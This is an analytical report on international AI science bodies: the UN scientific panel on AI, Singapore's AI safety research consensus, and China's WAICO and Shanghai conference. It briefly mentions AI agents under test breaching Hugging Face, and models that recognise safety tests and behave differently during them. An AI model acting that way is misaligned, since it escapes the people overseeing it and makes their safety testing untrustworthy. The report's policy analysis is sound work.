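The selection took less than five months:

1. **Open call.** Applications were open from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 came in from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.
2. **Review.** Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. The criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance of geography and gender.
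3. **List.** António Guterres, the secretary-general, recommended 19 women and 21 men.
4. **Vote.** In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

About one applicant in 65 succeeded. The 40 members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two. Cabo Verde has as many members as Britain or India. This spread of nationalities is good for the panel's legitimacy, but the selection procedure gave UN officials a lot of influence over a body meant to be independent of them. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that disliked one name had to accept or reject everyone.

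The United States and Paraguay voted against the list, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The American delegate had insisted on a recorded vote. She called the panel and its associated dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

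The panel has no power to regulate anything, so that part of the objection does not apply to it. But the American government's complaint was wider. In a September 2025 speech to the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Yet the United States had let the panel's founding resolution pass without a vote a month earlier. In February it forced a vote on the appointments but lost. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the same objection might have blocked them.

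Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said that, according to the available information, this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and so might have a conflict of interest. The resolution required the nominee to disclose such links but did not require the disclosure to be published, so other governments could not easily judge whether Ukraine was right.

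China's delegate urged the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the bloc Oweke had represented, and called for developing countries to be fairly included in shaping AI's future.

UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) reproduces a 19 June briefing from an automatic recording. At the briefing, the bloc went beyond asking for inclusion and asked whether the coming report would contain concrete recommendations, especially for developing countries. China hoped for practical and actionable ones. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, answered that there would be none, because recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. India agreed that the panel should not prescribe policy but wanted AI's benefits to get as much attention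 as its risks. Russia wanted the panel to stay strictly out of military matters. Bengio said that it had, although cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists were within its scope.

### A report in three months

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. Bengio, a Canadian, has a Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel then had less than four months to produce a report before governments met in Geneva.

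Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the resolution. Right after the vote, Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid over three days in April. The members settled the report's scope and structure, and volunteers from all the working groups formed a small editorial team to handle urgent decisions. Bengio told the General Assembly that the meeting had set the tone for the drafting, and asked governments to fund more like it. Spain needed little ability to attract participants, since the members had already agreed to serve, and it took on far less than the host of a permanent secretariat would. But because the members were still deciding how to work, the meeting was probably more useful to them than a larger conference a year later would have been.

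The panel divided the subject among seven working groups:

- the science of AI and where it is heading;
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture;
- the economy;
- security and the environment;
- human rights, information and democracy;
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety;
- management, governance and reliability.

Members ranked the groups by how much they could contribute to each. They could read the drafts and attend the meetings of every group, and most went to two or three meetings a week. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports more than 60 online meetings in total.

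The panel's FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for July. The members published a report on 1 July, but called it preliminary and put off their first comprehensive report until 2027. Delivering less than first announced has kept the panel on schedule so far, and was sensible given the time it had.

According to Ressa, disagreements between nations were not the hardest part, and members from every region easily reached consensus on the great majority of issues. As a co-chair, Ressa has an incentive to say this, but no member registered a formal dissent, although they had the chance. Ressa also told governments that consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, and that they should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". IPCC authors have faced the same pull towards the centre, and the UN AI Panel faces it even though no government takes part in its discussions.

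The panel uses thematic briefs to respond to the speed of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the first brief on 21 September. The brief covers the breach of the platform Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and the wider risk of losing control of such agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the incident to between May and July, so the panel published within three months of the incident's end. It released an "advance unedited version" in time for the yearly gathering of world leaders in New York. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Accepting less scrutiny in order to publish quickly is reasonable if readers know about it and the annual report later corrects any errors in the brief.

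The second brief, in November, covered how countries can build their capacity to use AI, which gave China and the developing countries some of what they had asked for. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own. The panel found that work on data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN staff, adds that systems which do well in English may perform much worse, and less safely, in other languages. In June, Ressa had given several examples of possible subjects for briefs, such as the environment and child safety, but neither of the first two briefs was on a subject she had named. The panel apparently adjusts its plans to events and to what governments ask for.

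### Who pays and who helps to write

The preliminary report thanks four donors, without whom it states the panel could not have done its work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The General Assembly had told the UN to support the panel within existing resources, so in practice the panel had to raise money elsewhere. The US government is not among the four donors, so the panel, unlike the IPCC, has no US government funding to lose. But it depends on very few governments, and a budget cut in Germany or Japan could hurt it.

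The report names 21 people in the secretariat. Governments got the mixed staff they had asked for, but ODET runs it. Nine of the 21, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, come from ODET, the office governments had been reluctant to give the job. ODET also handles fundraising and communications. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to their university on administrative matters. The other nine are rapporteurs from agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

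The panel's FAQ says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission". They promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and published UN regulations govern their conduct.

Those regulations do not cover how the panel's 40 members agree on a text. In February Britain's delegate asked the members to settle how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to make the rules public. In June Britain asked whether the panel would publish its method, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. The co-chairs described parts of the procedure but did not say whether they would publish it. As of early December 2026, the panel does not appear to have published any rules on these matters.

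Most of what outsiders know comes from that June briefing. Any member can challenge wording, add evidence or state that they cannot support a passage. Once the report is written, each member reads all of it and either signs off or dissents, and the report would record any dissent. The members worked out this arrangement in Madrid, and it prevents one person from blocking publication. The co-chairs also described continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality rules and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents.

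The procedure seems sound, but a reader of the report cannot tell how it worked in practice. The report claims "broad consensus" without giving a threshold, and Bengio said that members sometimes kept to points on which a sufficient majority agreed. If nobody dissented at the end, the evidence may have been clear, or the members may have already removed the disputed points. Without published minutes, it is also hard to know how active the Chinese, Russian and American members were, and so whether the panel passes the test of keeping rival blocs involved.

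In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not yet shown that it is independent. They object that the panel's report names donors without giving amounts or conditions, and omits declarations of members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture. Their proposed remedies include a published method, meeting summaries, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no donor can tie to a particular report. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel in 2024, so this is hardly criticism from an opponent. Most of the remedies would cost little, and the panel could adopt several of them without asking governments.

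### Haste, employers and breadth

The Assembly set the deadline by scheduling the first dialogue for July 2026. The members responded by calling the report preliminary and promising to update it. They seem to have omitted outside review, which the IPCC and the safety report both have. In its account of its work, the UN AI Panel mentions wider consultation with outside experts only as a future step. The haste would matter much less if the 2027 report went through outside review.

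Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry while four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at big American technology firms. The resolution permits this because it limits each company to two members but does not limit the number of companies. Ressa replies that members serve as individuals and discuss any concern about undue influence openly with one another. The ozone panels gained a lot from industry engineers. Four members cannot outvote the other 36, but they might still shape the passages on subjects they know best. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual declarations of interests in a searchable database. If the UN AI Panel did the same, readers could check whether a member had a stake in a finding.

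Industry also affects the evidence. The preliminary report warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems. According to Tucker and colleagues, the report itself relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from people close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. A panel can hardly avoid this while companies hold most of the data, but it could mark which findings depend on a company's own tests. The panel also drew on the safety report, which Ressa called a very significant source. Bengio chairs both, so a mistake in one could easily end up in the other, and governments should not treat agreement between the two as two independent opinions.

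The seven working groups cover a very wide range of subjects for 40 people with other jobs, and governments keep asking for more. The European Union alone suggested briefs on nine subjects, from children to cybersecurity. This breadth helps the panel gain acceptance because nearly every government finds something it cares about, but it also spreads the panel's expertise thinly. Tucker and colleagues think that the preliminary report nevertheless favours advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent members. Bengio replies that the whole panel chose the themes for their relevance to policy. His reply explains who decided, but not why some risks received more space. A short published ranking of the risks, with reasons, would be more convincing.

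### An argument about a definition

Eryk Salvaggio makes a more basic objection in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), which compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also omits the term, but it describes a system that somebody "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience in the form of data.

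Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI look like something that nobody built, and that policies based on it will let companies escape responsibility. The report names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, which partly addresses this objection. Salvaggio quotes that finding but argues that the definition undermines it.

The criticism of the wording is fair. The predicted effect on policy is less convincing, because a law can define AI without mentioning its makers and still impose duties on them, as the AI Act does on companies that supply AI systems. Salvaggio also sees Bengio's concern with existential risk in the definition, but this is hard to establish for a text that 40 people drafted together, and the OECD had begun the change of language three years earlier. Still, negotiators like to copy definitions from official reports, and the panel could meet most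 of the objection by adding that people design these systems and choose their purposes.

### What would show that governments use the findings?

The resolution that created the panel also created its main audience, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The meeting lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Like the panel, it cannot make rules. The panel must present its annual report there, which gives the report a fixed date and the guaranteed hearing that GPAI's reports lacked.

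The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Delegates had five days to read the preliminary report beforehand. South Korea had asked for an advance copy so that delegations could prepare. In a summary published in September, the co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, must lead governments towards "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, at which the Assembly may also decide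 the panel's future. By then, governments will have seen only one comprehensive report from the panel.

Praise in speeches is weak evidence that governments use the panel's work, because delegates praise nearly every UN report. The common understandings will be a better test. The science will have influenced the negotiation if they contain specific findings from the panel, especially ones that some governments would have preferred to leave out, but probably not if they merely welcome the panel's work. Renewal in 2027 would show that governments want the panel to exist, but they might want it for prestige or representation, without reading much of what it writes.

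Evidence could also come from outside New York. A regulator might cite the report when setting a rule, or a court might rely on it, as the Dutch supreme court relied on the IPCC. But a government may cite a finding to defend a decision it has already made, so the strongest evidence would be a government changing course after a report or brief and giving the finding as its reason.

Such cases are most likely in countries without their own testing institute. According to the preliminary report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The American, Chinese and British governments can ask their own experts, but a health ministry in a small country often cannot. If such a ministry chose to adapt an open model to a local language because of the November brief, that would be better evidence that the panel's work is used than any resolution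 welcoming it.

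## How did Singapore bring American and Chinese researchers to one text?

The Singapore Exchange asks researchers what they still need to find out. People who disagree about the size of a risk can often agree that somebody should measure it. That makes the task easier than that of the UN AI Panel, which has to tell 193 governments what AI can do and how much harm it may cause.

The first exchange took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It ran alongside the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference held in Singapore that year, according to Wancore's *Singapore's vision for AI safety bridges the US-China divide*, a repost of a WIRED article. Many of the people Singapore wanted were therefore probably already in town. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)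 dates the resulting text to 8 May, twelve days later.

The Paris summit had ended in February without American or British signatures. Davies (2025) reported in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan and write the Singapore text, thought Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

The second exchange took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, apparently not alongside a big conference. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organises the exchange. Its *International Scientific Exchange 2026* lists the venue as a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa and includes 17 May in the event. Attendance was again above 100, with participants from 13 countries, and a longer report came out in July.

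### From old reviews to a new draft

According to the first edition of the Singapore Consensus (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft before participants arrived in Singapore. The committee drew mainly on the International AI Safety Report, along with thirteen other reviews and research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British AI safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency.

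All the participants then commented on the draft, first in writing and later in person. The writers revised it over several rounds and tried to keep only points of broad agreement. They repeated the procedure for the second edition, starting from the 2025 text. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, calls itself a "living document" that stays open to comments, whereas the nuclear-test experts of 1958 had no such way to revise their report.

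This is a quick way to get a hundred people to agree, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the first draft. It is much harder for participants to propose a different structure in two days than to object to a paragraph.

The published texts leave out most disagreement. They record no votes or formal dissents, whereas a member of the UN AI Panel can at least ask to have a dissent noted. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and so avoid the subjects on which Americans and Chinese would be most likely to disagree. To deal with arguments about terms such as "artificial general intelligence", the writers include a glossary that explains only how they use each term, without claiming that other definitions are worse. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, the contributors also acknowledge that they do not all agree on how to rank the research topics, which is a considerable gap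 in a list of priorities.

Contributors take part in a personal capacity, so an engineer from Huawei can help with the text without committing Huawei to anything.

### Who was in the room

The 2026 edition names a steering committee of 14. By the location of each member's institution, it compares with the 2025 planning committee as follows:

| Location | 2025 (8 members) | 2026 (14 members) |
| --- | --- | --- |
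| United States | 3: Berkeley (2), MIT | 4: Berkeley (2), Future of Life Institute, Frontier Model Forum |
| Canada | 2: Mila | 2: Mila |
| China | 2: Tsinghua University | 5: Tsinghua University (2), Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Concordia AI |
| Singapore | 1: Nanyang Technological University | 3: Nanyang Technological University, National University of Singapore, IMDA |

North American institutions lost their majority on the committee, going from five of eight seats to six of fourteen. China's share rose from a quarter to more than a third. If the committee ever had to vote, the three Singaporean members would decide any split between the North American and Chinese members. Nobody on the committee works in Europe, India, Japan, Africa or Latin America, even though the title includes the word "global".

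Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang all worked on the safety report too. Such overlaps must make recruiting easier, but they also make agreement between the forums less impressive.

The seven-person secretariat matters at least as much as the committee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists four people from IMDA, two from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and one from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The secretariat therefore includes people who know the researchers on each side. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, works at Concordia AI, and the other two are at Harvard and Cambridge. In 2025, two Tsinghua professors sat on the committee that prepared the draft, but all five writing coordinators came from MIT, Mila and IMDA. The second edition was the first to have people from a Chinese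 organisation among its writing coordinators and secretariat.

The choice of American partner is more debatable. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning organisation, best known for its 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Seven people, including Tegmark, appear under its name in the 2026 edition, as many as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Scale AI combined. A sceptical reader might suspect that the institute steers the agenda, but the host does not share its position on a pause. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was too late to ask for one (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

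The contributor lists show who else came:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American-owned AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Chinese technology companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Government testing institutes | Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Britain, Japan, South Korea |
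| American officials | One, from New York City's technology office | None |

The biggest change is that five Chinese companies took part, since none reviewed the 2026 safety report. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent were still missing, as were the American companies Amazon and xAI. The number of people listed from Chinese organisations rose from 15 to 22, while the number from the five American-owned developers present both times fell from 10 to 6.

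No US federal official appears in either edition. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, attended in 2025, but the Americans on the list appear to have been researchers and company staff. The European Union's AI Office took part both times, and India's technology ministry joined in 2026.

China's government was closer to the work. Two contributors in 2026 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that has also published safety commitments signed by leading Chinese developers. Washington has given no public reason for its absence, but the absence fits the pattern of American behaviour elsewhere, since Singapore could offer neither American control of the draft nor a process without China.

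### Why safety research?

The organisers chose a subject that they call an "area of mutual interest". An AI accident or a large cyberattack in one country can hurt people in another and may turn the public against the technology everywhere, so each side gains if the other's systems are safer. Some safety knowledge, such as the point at which a model's skills become dangerous, does little to help anyone build a stronger model. Tegmark and colleagues compare such knowledge to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers.

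The argument leans on Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, who are more cautious. They describe four ways in which a state could lose from working with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate damage. They then consider four kinds of joint work:

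| Joint work | Attraction | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification: checking claims about an AI system or a data centre | Both sides can trust a method they built together | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware; a partner hides a back door in the method |
| Protocols: agreed good practice, such as a definition of an AI incident | Mostly writes down what everyone already knows | States and companies push standards that favour them |
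| Infrastructure: shared computing power and software | Makes work in different countries compatible | A partner tampers with it or uses it for something else |
| Evaluations: tests of what a model can do | Allied institutes already run them together | Tests of weapons knowledge can reveal state secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two easier for rivals than the last two. Tegmark and colleagues cite the paper when they list "certain" risk evaluations among the promising areas. This slightly overstates the paper's support, because Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the harder cases, though they do not rule them out. The paper is also not independent support for the Consensus, because Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both.

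Safety and capability are also harder to separate than the aircraft comparison implies. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers like the higher-rated ones. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models behave as intended, but it also improved their performance. A government that wants to stay ahead therefore has reason to hesitate before sharing similar techniques.

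Governments have sometimes shared safety technology with rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. Researchers need less persuading to cooperate, since Chinese scientists have been the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety since 2017. But a president who sees AI as a contest may think it a mistake to share even a little. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as telling reporters in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

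### What the second meeting added

The 2025 edition sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of the control area. It covers preparing for failures that prevention doesn't stop. Casper and Mindermann say resilience became a separate area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough.

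Within this structure, the emphasis changed a good deal. The 2026 contributors singled out three problems as critical after the past year's events:

- misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent;
- models that anyone can download and modify, which they put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones;
- systems that resist oversight, for example by recognising a safety test and behaving differently during it.

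One delicate subject in the text is downloadable models. Alibaba and Meta have both released such models, and both had staff among the contributors. The text acknowledges the models' benefits for research and warns that users can strip out their safeguards. It recommends research into safeguards that are harder to remove, and tests of what a model could do if somebody deliberately retrained it for harm. It makes no recommendation on whether companies should stop releasing these models, so an American security official and a Chinese developer could both accept the proposed research while disagreeing about what to do in the meantime.

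The more original addition is a companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It sets out ten principles, including "least privilege", under which an agent gets only the access its task requires, and the principle that people must be able to interrupt an agent. For each principle, it describes what the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union have asked for and what developers already do. American and Chinese standards bodies were drafting rules for agents at the time, so the comparison could help them avoid needless differences. The report describes its findings as exploratory.

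The second meeting therefore updated the agenda but removed very little. Measurement science no longer has its own heading, though most other topics remain. The new summary for policymakers lists several urgent directions under each of seven policy areas.

### Did anyone act on it?

*Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by representatives of Singapore's IMDA, presents the first edition as a research roadmap and a common language for South-East Asian governments. There is little evidence that anyone has followed the roadmap. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, welcomed "offers of funding" for projects the Consensus had prioritised, but named no funder or sum.

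Two programmes in Singapore fit the agenda without any stated link to it. The government will spend more than S$1 billion (about US$779 million) on public AI research through 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a local organisation whose staff contributed to the Consensus, set up a three-month research fellowship for autumn 2026. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* promises mentors from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, among others, and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. The fellowship is small, but unlike the exchange itself, it pays people to do research under mentors from both East and West.

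No American or Chinese developer appears to have announced a change of plan because of either edition. Even if one took up a listed topic, it would be hard to credit Singapore, because the first draft already drew on research agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The clearest resemblance is in Singapore's own diplomacy. Shared incident reporting recurs throughout the 2026 edition. In September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, named incident reporting, evaluation and safeguards as practical matters on which countries could agree (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international incident-reporting pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*,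 2026). Neither proposal is known to have come from the exchange, and Singapore might well have made both without it.

### A neutral host or a cheap agreement?

The joint text may owe little to Singapore, and many of the contributors might have signed a similar list in Geneva or Dubai. They promised no money, data or access to their models, left policy out and did not settle the ranking. Tegmark told Davies that companies could share their concerns in Singapore without sharing their "secret sauce", which helps explain why they came and why so little followed.

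This explanation is probably right about the text, but it undervalues the relationships behind it. The Group of Scientific Experts also started far from any treaty, but its members ran seismic tests together. The nearest equivalent for Singapore would be for American and Chinese laboratories to run the same test on the same harmless model and compare results, or to try out a verification method. Either would show whether the two sides can still agree when the result might embarrass one of them.

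Singapore's neutrality should matter more for work of that kind, because the participants would need somebody to hold the data. In the article that Wancore reposted, Tegmark said the country appeals because it gets along with both East and West. It also has no leading AI company to protect. Teo was frank that the government has a commercial motive. Singapore cannot outspend the biggest powers, so it wants to attract business as a place where people trust AI. That motive is compatible with good hosting, since a reputation for favouring Washington or Beijing would hurt Singapore's appeal to business.

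But Singapore is also becoming an advocate for international controls on AI. It has joined over 20 countries in backing a call for control of the most advanced AI, and Balakrishnan used the September speech to propose a UN framework convention on AI safety. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI. If American officials come to see the exchange as the scientific branch of a campaign for a treaty, Singapore may find it harder to recruit Americans, even if the agenda remains technical.

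China has invited Singapore to join WAICO, its new organisation in Shanghai. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported in September that Singapore's government would consider the invitation alongside its broader dealings with China and others. Joining would not necessarily end the exchange, since Chinese researchers still come even though Singapore belongs to the American-convened network of testing institutes. But American companies would have to consider how Washington would view their sending staff to Sentosa.

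## What happens when China hosts, or when Washington and Beijing talk directly?

WAICO, which China has invited Singapore to join, is an organisation of governments, not a scientific forum. It is meant mainly to bring training, technology and business contacts to developing countries. Scientists who go to China to discuss AI are more likely to attend the World AI Conference, an older yearly event in Shanghai.

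### How WAICO is built

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 while opening that year's conference (China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at an Asia-Pacific summit where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions, according to Brookings. The Chinese government was still inviting countries to join in June 2026 (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai with António Guterres present (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more soon followed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*,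 2026).

The agreement sets up a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. The council may admit any outside state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer and may create subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives this description in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which mentions no scientific panel. The council could presumably create one as a subsidiary body, but governments would then decide how much freedom its experts had.

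WAICO's three priorities are capacity-building (including training and joint research), matching countries that want AI applications with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. Only the joint research could grow into a scientific forum. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it.

Of the 37 members, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that they cover nearly half the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for more than a third of those people. No major Western democracy has joined, but the members include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so not all of them are China's political allies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, three of the six countries that had joined GPAI from outside the OECD, now belong to the Chinese organisation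 as well.

### The conference in Shanghai

The World AI Conference is partly a trade fair. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited in July 2026, and officials had announced over 140 forums. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of a Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. These official figures suggest that China has little trouble attracting foreign researchers, even though its government is one of the two main rivals in AI, but they don't show how many of the experts work on safety.

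The 2025 conference had more than 1,000 high-level guests. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns that people may lose control of AI, spoke there. Around the same time, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues describe the 2026 conference's safety discussions in detail in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, published by the Asia Society. They found the most practical proposal in a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. Speakers argued that countries do not need identical laws if their systems can work together. Countries could agree on a vocabulary for AI incidents, a common form for reporting them, and thresholds for deciding which are serious. They could also recognise each other's safety tests. The speakers cited as a precedent the Incidents at Sea Agreement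 of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies.

Several people also told Alvin Wang Graylin, without being asked, that they would support an international standard for safety testing modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a method for testing models and agents throughout their development. The sessions seem to have produced proposals and contacts but no agreed text like the Singapore Consensus.

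Graylin and Paul Triolo formed different impressions of how seriously China takes these risks. Graylin reports that Chinese companies generally treat safety as a matter of obeying the rules, and that regulators care mostly about controlling information. Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking". A year earlier, foreigners had asked where China's AI safety institute was. In 2026 Triolo found that a network of laboratories, universities, standards bodies and developers divided the work.

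Both impressions can be accurate, since researchers may be well ahead of companies and regulators. The leadership's language has changed. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech at the conference contained his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Arcesati adds that it is not yet clear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

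The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to run joint tests with foreign scientists, but it builds its own models, gets government support and may evaluate competitors' products. Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. Chinese researchers told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but did not expect the United States to honour an agreement. Some also argued that American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. That is plausible, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

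### Rival institution or training programme?

The case for calling WAICO a rival starts with standards. If Chinese experts train a country's officials and Chinese companies supply its systems, the country may adopt Chinese technical rules without voting on them. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have helped shape UN standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted. In July, Xi promised to use WAICO to help align global rules and technical standards. A State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that Chinese offers of partnership tend to leave countries dependent on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as GPAI.

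Supporters of the other view can point to China's offers. At the conference, Xi announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with South-East Asian and African regional organisations. Guterres has asked rich countries to pay for similar support through a proposed Global Fund for AI, which would cover skills, data and affordable computing power. Developing countries want such help. In the consultations before the UN's July dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

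One of the standards examples also supports this view. China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, and according to Capelouto, all the major car-making powers backed them. A country that can get its drafts accepted at the UN has less need for a separate organisation to spread them.

WAICO membership also does not seem to tie countries to Chinese suppliers. Cameroon, a founding member, is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. Tanzania joined although the head of its technology commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" and is developing a national model that start-ups can combine with either American or Chinese systems. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

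Graylin thinks the suspicious reading is right about China's intent and the friendlier one is right about the programme's substance. That fits the evidence from the first few months, but a training programme can spread standards as a side effect, so the substance could change while the founding agreement stays the same. The first work programme should make the direction clearer. If the council creates a working group on testing and fills it with Chinese drafts, WAICO will be doing roughly what the United States does in the network of testing institutes. Graylin recommends that Western governments watch this from inside as observers.

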